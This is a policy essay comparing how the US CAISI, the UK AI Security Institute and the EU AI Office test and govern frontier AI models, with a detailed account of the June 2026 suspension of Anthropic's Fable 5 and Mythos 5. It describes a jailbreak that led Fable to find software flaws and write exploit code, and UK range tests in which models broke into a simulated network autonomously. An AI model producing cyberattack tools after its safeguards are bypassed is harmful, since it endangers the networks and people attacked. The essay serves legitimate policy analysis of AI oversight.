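The Biden administration announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety in Britain. The institute began with a budget of $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The headline of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", but CAISI is still the more familiar name.

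NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main contact in government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and helps companies develop voluntary standards. The document also lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That would be a strange task for a regulator, and it suggests that the administration sees CAISI largely as a service to the industry.

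No statute establishes CAISI, so a Commerce Secretary can rename or redirect it without asking Congress. In June 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure.

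Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers even that too little for the work. The FDA's budget for human drugs is about 250 times the $10 million figure. The centre's British counterpart has about eight times as much money as the centre, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which describes the centre as "tiny".

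CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been acting director. In October the White House was planning to bring three senior CAISI officials under science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre.

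Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please technology companies, while others hope that the move will bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, because working close to decision-makers gives a technical office more influence, but no statute protects CAISI's findings from their interference.

### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* later announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government renegotiated the older agreements to match the new administration's priorities. The agreements provide for testing models before release and for "targeted research".

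Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 2026) gives a better idea of what good access involves. The company promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and, separately, to the safeguards around them. Testers need both because someone who sees only the protected version cannot easily tell how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed. Anthropic also promised computing power, staff to work alongside the testers, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. CAISI testers still depend on the developer's goodwill to keep these promises, whereas NRC inspectors can enter a control room without an invitation.

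CAISI's recent public evaluations have mostly concerned Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026. In between, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged Moonshot AI's model the most capable from China at its release in November 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at that time. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in cyber tasks.

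CAISI compares models on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model that solves half of a set of tasks has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves about 91%. Another 400 points bring the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99%. The second step adds far fewer percentage points than the first, although both multiply the odds by ten.

GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, but NIST (2026) warned that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. The capability results therefore matter more than the safeguard results for an open-weight model.

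CAISI needs no agreement to run tests of this kind, because the weights are already public. Its findings about American models are more sensitive, and in June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting the centre. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, and asked the White House to let it publish where possible. The GLM-5.2 assessment still came out in July, so the ban was not total, but by November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's tests are the equivalent of the crash tests run by the US car-safety agency, which also publishes its results and sets national standards. The public now sees little of what CAISI learns, and its tests do not lead to binding standards.

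### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Its text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a testing process, and required them to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) note that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones.

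The order applies to "covered frontier models", which it defines by what they can do. The three agencies must develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director then decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting CISA and White House officials. This avoids the main weakness of a training-compute threshold, which can miss a dangerous model trained with little compute. But the definition covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless it also crossed the cyber threshold. Because the benchmark is classified, it is also hard for developers to work out for themselves whether their models qualify.

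The order invites developers to do three things, all of them voluntary:

- They can ask the government whether a model in development is covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, with protection for trade secrets.
- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access, for example companies that defend critical infrastructure.

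The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. Tom's Hardware reported that the period was 90 days in a draft from May.

Section 3(c) of the order only stops officials from reading the section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing. A later section preserves any authority that other laws already give government departments. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used authority of that kind to require a licence for two models.

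### How the government stopped Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

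Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of this and contacted Anthropic. The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official said that the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

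At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The company now needed a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, and could face penalties for not complying. The restriction covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Because the letter took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

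On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

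Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. The announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. According to a letter that Reuters saw and DW described, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and address them proactively, among other things. Fable returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

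### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But a ban on every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. It was also the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

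Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter relied on it to require a licence even for Anthropic to help a French student with an essay. The second, which fits better, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

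Even if the department could control the models as a technology, it still had to show that foreigners' use of them was an export. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the weights would probably count. But an ordinary user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself release it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover.

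The government has two possible replies. One is that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (a process called distillation), so access gradually gives the technology away. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat showing someone that program as a release.

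Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This is the stronger argument, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted whether existing law covered it.

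Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay called it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the question undecided. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions of this kind from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic had no right to comment beforehand and only limited grounds to sue afterwards.

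### The security case and Cato's objection

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly explained the government's position. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that a jailbreak could make Fable produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities.

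If that was right, the government had a strong case. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a broad failure of Fable's safeguards would have given the public a tool that Anthropic thought safe only for selected defenders. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, possibly within weeks. Ordinary rule-making would have been far too slow for such a danger, so any serious regime for frontier models needs some way to act within hours.

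Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It reported that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, older models. It also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the government's standard would block nearly every new release. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but described them specifically enough for others to check, whereas the government at first gave the company only verbal evidence. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about this particular jailbreak. The government's wider worry is still reasonable, since Anthropic itself expects someone will eventually find a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

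Export control was also a poor fit for the danger because it restricts foreigners, and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might shut out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes the whole process. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI but thinks the government has created something worse, a disguised licensing system. The FDA at least has to follow a statute, give reasons and allow appeals. In June nobody outside the government knew what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough, and Anthropic got its models back through private negotiations.

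Londoño claims that nobody could challenge the government, which goes slightly too far given the lawsuit. Londoño also concludes that companies that refuse the "pseudo-voluntary" tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic had taken part in testing before the release and lost its models anyway. The problem may be worse than Londoño suggests, because even a developer that cooperates fully gets no protection. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes Fable as "reviewed and cleared" before its launch, but the June order set up no procedure for clearing a model. CAISI can tell a developer what it found, but it cannot promise that the rest of the government will accept those findings.

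Secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. In February the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the White House also reportedly held up an OpenAI release, which suggests Anthropic was not the only target. Publishing the reasons for the controls would have helped the government as much as Anthropic.

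A government with no AI regulator can therefore still stop a frontier model quickly if it has a broad power written for some other purpose and the company obeys. Anthropic had no published standard, written findings, deadline for review or independent appeal, all of which normally come with such a power. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out how. Londoño also wants Congress to write the rules, but would give the regulator much less power.

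### What a statute would change

In early June, days after the executive order, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would give CAISI a basis in law and much more money, but no power to write binding rules for developers. The table draws on the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office and on Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

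| | CAISI in late 2026 | CAISI under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Directions from the Commerce Secretary | An act of Congress, with authority that ends after three years |
| Money | About $10 million a year | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees |
| Standards for developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Information | Whatever developers agree to share | Compulsory incident and audit reports |
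| Power to stop a model | None | None, though federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an injunction |

The act itself would impose the binding duties. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework, a written account of how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. Under the draft, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

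Fines could reach $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The largest companies could bear that, but it would cripple a company just above the revenue threshold.

Each large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by CAISI. Twice a year, the IVO would check whether the developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough, and report to CAISI. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objects that these audits could expose trade secrets.

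Licensing might give CAISI more influence than the word "voluntary" suggests. The centre could revoke an IVO's licence for using obsolete methods, which would give assessors good reason to follow its latest guidance and developers good reason to satisfy their assessors. But this influence would take time to build, and CAISI's authority would expire after three years, possibly soon after it hired the experts whom the draft would let it pay above normal government rates.

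The draft also would not make CAISI independent, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director. Trahan's summary lists no new limit on export controls, so the Secretary could presumably send another letter like the June 12 one. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar such improvised action.

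## The UK AI Security Institute: a state testing body outside the regulators

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same work as CAISI, with far more money but no more legal power. Its staff test frontier models, study how well safeguards hold, and advise ministers. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it authority over developers, so it cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Several British regulators can do some of these things, but each deals with AI only in its own field, and none is responsible for examining frontier models.

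### From safety to security

The UK government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million. That November, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

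The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It had tested for weapons and cyber abilities from the start, and it still studies whether people can keep advanced AI under control. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about that control problem on November 29, 2026. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports their warning that nobody knows how to make a model consistently do what its developers intend. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

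Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next day, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Ministers could presumably also ask it not to publish, since no statute protects its right to do so. So far the institute has been much more open than CAISI.

In 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Taxpayers fund it, so it does not rely on money from the companies it tests, whereas the FDA is partly funded by the companies it regulates. Ministers can, however, cut the institute's budget. The latest Budget added £500 million for a package that includes frontier AI testing, AI-based cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office gave no separate figure for the institute.

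### Testing by consent

At Bletchley Park, several leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since given the institute early access to some models. Each company decides which version to share, when, and for how long.

Unless a model's weights are public, only the developer can supply a version without safeguards. If the company declines, the institute can wait for the release and test the model with its safeguards, as any customer could, but it will learn much less.

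In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The institute had no legal power to demand access. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked about the report in the House of Commons, and Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but might also help keep people safer.

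The US government can also limit the institute's access to models. The export controls it imposed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June applied, on their face, to the institute's British testers. Even if a British law compelled access, an American company would still have to obey American export controls.

No British law requires a developer to wait for the institute's results before releasing a model, so giving the institute access late can undermine its testing as much as refusing access. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, and OpenAI published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, on November 17. If OpenAI had handed the model over a week later, the institute would have been testing a model already on sale.

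Companies have reasons to cooperate anyway. They get expert testing from people with links to the intelligence services, and they can tell customers about it. The arrangement has also served Britain well. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) credits the institute with giving the country "international standing that capital cannot buy". The weakness is that a developer can withhold a model when it expects embarrassing results.

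### The Zero Energy test

AISI's report of December 1, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, shows what a capable testing body can find out. It describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far, a simulated computer network that a model must break into by itself. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ones.

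The Zero Energy range imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute had deliberately left a weak route into its earlier ranges but left none in this one, so a model had to find a way in that the designers did not know about. The institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The work took five months. The institute expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time the institute used it.

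| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The medians are a better guide than GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which headlines focused on. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute cautions that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

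Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of how the model performs on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed every time in only about one set of twelve attempts in 20, so the real rate is probably higher. However, because all the runs were on one network, they are much weaker evidence of how the model would do on others. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network has fewer ways in but is also easier to search.

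The test was easier than a real attack in at least two ways. The range had automated security controls but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. The institute also made a setup mistake that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking into the network. The next version of the range will test the two stages separately, with some runs starting outside the network and others inside it.

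In other respects the results may understate the danger. The models had no internet access, and the institute calls its findings "a floor" because better methods might improve the models' performance. It also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, behaviour it had not seen before in its ranges.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a private test, reached a more cautious result. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but did not show that it could successfully attack fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because the testers used different targets and the institute's setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular also reported an average success rate of 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, compared with 100% in simulated network attacks. That gap suggests the missing security team may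 have mattered a lot.

### Why a test result is not yet a rule

If a British regulator with the FDA's powers had received these results on November 14, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it could reasonably have concluded that the model was dangerous without its safeguards. That conclusion would have justified ordering OpenAI to protect the weights against theft and to vet anyone who wanted a version with fewer restrictions. The regulator could also have justified giving an early warning to the people who defend important networks.

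The institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, so the regulator could not have used the result to decide whether the public version was safe. It would also have needed a test of how much skill and effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The American government's dispute with Anthropic in June was about this question, since both sides already knew that the underlying model was powerful.

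It would also have lacked a fair comparison, because the institute had not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy. A ban on GPT-6.2 Astra might therefore have left an equally capable rival on sale. And a ban would have had drawbacks that cyber ranges don't measure. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study, describes officials exploring how to use frontier models to defend public bodies against attack.

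Any decision would also have had an effect for only a limited time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by less than they had in 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. It warned that this did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the latest jumps in cyber ability. But if the gap stays that small, a regulator that restricts a closed model may give defenders only a few more months to prepare.

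However good the tests are, someone must still decide which test counts, what result triggers a duty, and what the developer must then do. OpenAI has decided these matters for itself. Under its internal framework, a model's cyber abilities are "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical, particularly on the second condition.

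The rating had consequences because OpenAI chose to attach them. According to Thesis9, the company told the *Guardian* that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who wanted broader access. OpenAI could redefine "Critical" next year, and the institute could only object. A drug trial has legal force because a statute requires substantial evidence and the FDA has worked out what that means, but nobody has done the equivalent for Zero Energy.

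A statute would do better to describe the dangerous ability in general terms and let a technical office choose and replace the tests. Writing the Zero Energy test into law would be a mistake, since models solved it on its first use. The office would have to keep some details of its tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them, but this would make its decisions harder to challenge.

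Without a rule, the government has mostly responded to test results by warning potential victims. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said British businesses "should be worried", according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development. In December the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models had changed the risks they all faced. The advice was sensible, but it left potential targets to protect themselves.

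### Existing regulators and common principles

British governments chose early on to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this policy through several changes of prime minister. To control harmful online content, for instance, the government first proposed a new regulator, then gave the job to Ofcom, which already oversaw broadcasting and telecommunications. A 2022 policy paper asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles to AI, to focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to prefer guidance to new burdens.

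A white paper in 2023 settled on five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

The principles are not law, and each regulator applies them through its existing powers, some of which are strong. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can demand information and fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom's fines under the Online Safety Act can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

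If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority can ask whether it treats customers fairly, and the Information Commissioner can ask how it uses their data. Each knows far more about its own field than a new AI agency would. But they may give the bank conflicting instructions, and the government conceded in 2021 that its approach risked inconsistency and overlap. Four of the main regulators coordinate through a joint forum set up in 2020.

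The arrangement works much less well for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. If a criminal used such a model to steal patients' records, the Information Commissioner could investigate whether the hospital had protected them properly. But the Commissioner would have no obvious case against the developer, which never held the records. Ritchie and colleagues note that the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 made people worry that regulating only the uses of AI might not be enough. The government responded by creating the institute, which could study the models themselves, but the government did not regulate their development.

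### The case for a frontier regulator

Ritchie and colleagues propose to fill this gap with a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. It would work alongside the existing regulators, which would keep responsibility for their own fields. They also propose separate measures against the risks from AI tools for biological design.

Under principles-based regulation, the law sets a general duty and the regulator judges whether a company has met it. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, requires firms to conduct their business with "due skill, care and diligence". A similar duty for AI might require developers to keep the risk of catastrophic misuse low, without prescribing a particular filter or test. This approach suits a field whose best methods change every few months, and it would let a regulator act on results like Zero Energy's without first writing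 a new rule.

Ritchie and colleagues present the costs mainly as a conflict with the government's other aims for AI, which are economic growth and better public services. They recommend flexibility partly for that reason. They also acknowledge that Britain has limited international leverage. It lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the European Union's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. A developer that found British rules too demanding could release its models there late, or not at all. Britain has more leverage over Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

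General duties also leave companies unsure in advance what will satisfy the regulator, and they require a regulator with enough expertise and confidence to challenge companies. Britain has already experienced these problems in finance. The Financial Services Authority relied heavily on principles before the banking crisis of 2007–2008, and in 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that the approach does not work with people who have no principles. An AI regulator would probably also need some firm rules, for example on reporting incidents and giving testers access.

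The institute already has much of the expertise that such a regulator would need, but if the two were merged, developers might share less with testers who could punish them. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can compel companies to produce evidence, but it only recommends changes and leaves the rules to the FAA. Parliament could similarly give the institute a legal right to test models and leave enforcement to another body.

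### The delayed bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won the election, but by January 2026 the government had not produced a bill. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one speaker complained that the government had stalled, leaving companies to prepare for rules that might be heavy-handed or might never come. The Conservative peer Lord Holmes had introduced his own bill to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

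In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. On November 30 Burnham set out his position to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the Commons' other committees. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office published. Under these guardrails, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must have confidence that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

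Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. He offered the institute's expertise to other governments and to companies that want independent evaluations. The announcement did not include an AI bill. In early December he indicated that international principles should come before one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

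This order is defensible because most frontier developers are American and would find it harder to avoid rules that several large economies share. But a compact would not by itself oblige a company to admit independent experts or report an incident. Each country would still need a way to enforce it, so Britain would probably have to pass a law eventually.

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that break the rules. It would also cover data centres and managed IT providers. The developer of an AI model used in an attack would still decide whether to let the institute test its next model.

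## The European Commission's AI Office: binding powers over general-purpose models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the legal powers that the British institute lacks. It can demand documents and access from developers of general-purpose models, require changes, take models off the European market and impose fines. These powers come from the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. The Commission exercises them through its AI Office, which it created in January 2024.

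Under the Act's definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the Office is not a separate legal body. The EU budget pays for it, and a developer can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts in Luxembourg.

### Which models fall under the systemic-risk rules

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one with no office in Europe. Each must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

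That is hard to measure, so Article 51 adds a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the usual American one. For a standard language model, engineers estimate about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above 10^25, while a model with 70 billion parameters and the same data needs 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

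The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should often hear about a model well before its release.

A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that had trained a model inefficiently might show that the model scored far below the most capable models on every relevant test. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply.

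The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a wide reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

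Better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute, while cheaper hardware takes more unremarkable models past the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can therefore change the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, by delegated act, which is much quicker than amending the Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three. The power to designate individual models matters more for safety, though, because it lets the Commission deal with a dangerous model trained on little compute without waiting for a new threshold.

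### How the Code of Practice makes the duties specific

Article 55 gives developers of systemic-risk models four extra duties, all in general terms. For example, developers must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity, but the article does not specify what protections they must build. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail.

| Duty in the Act | What the Code adds |
|---|---|
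| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Test for at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Normally bring in outside testers |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model |
| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
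| Protect the model and its hardware | State which attackers the defences should stop, including criminals outside the company and insiders |

The Act does not require general-purpose models to be approved before release. The developer normally sends the AI Office its report on a model by the time of release, and does not have to wait for the Office to agree with it.

Thirteen independent experts chaired the drafting, which involved about a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. Participants had two weeks to send written comments on the first draft (IEU Monitoring, 2024). The chairs aimed to keep measures proportionate to the risk and the developer's size.

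More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta still has to obey the Act. A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that such a company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that non-signatories might receive more requests for information and access.

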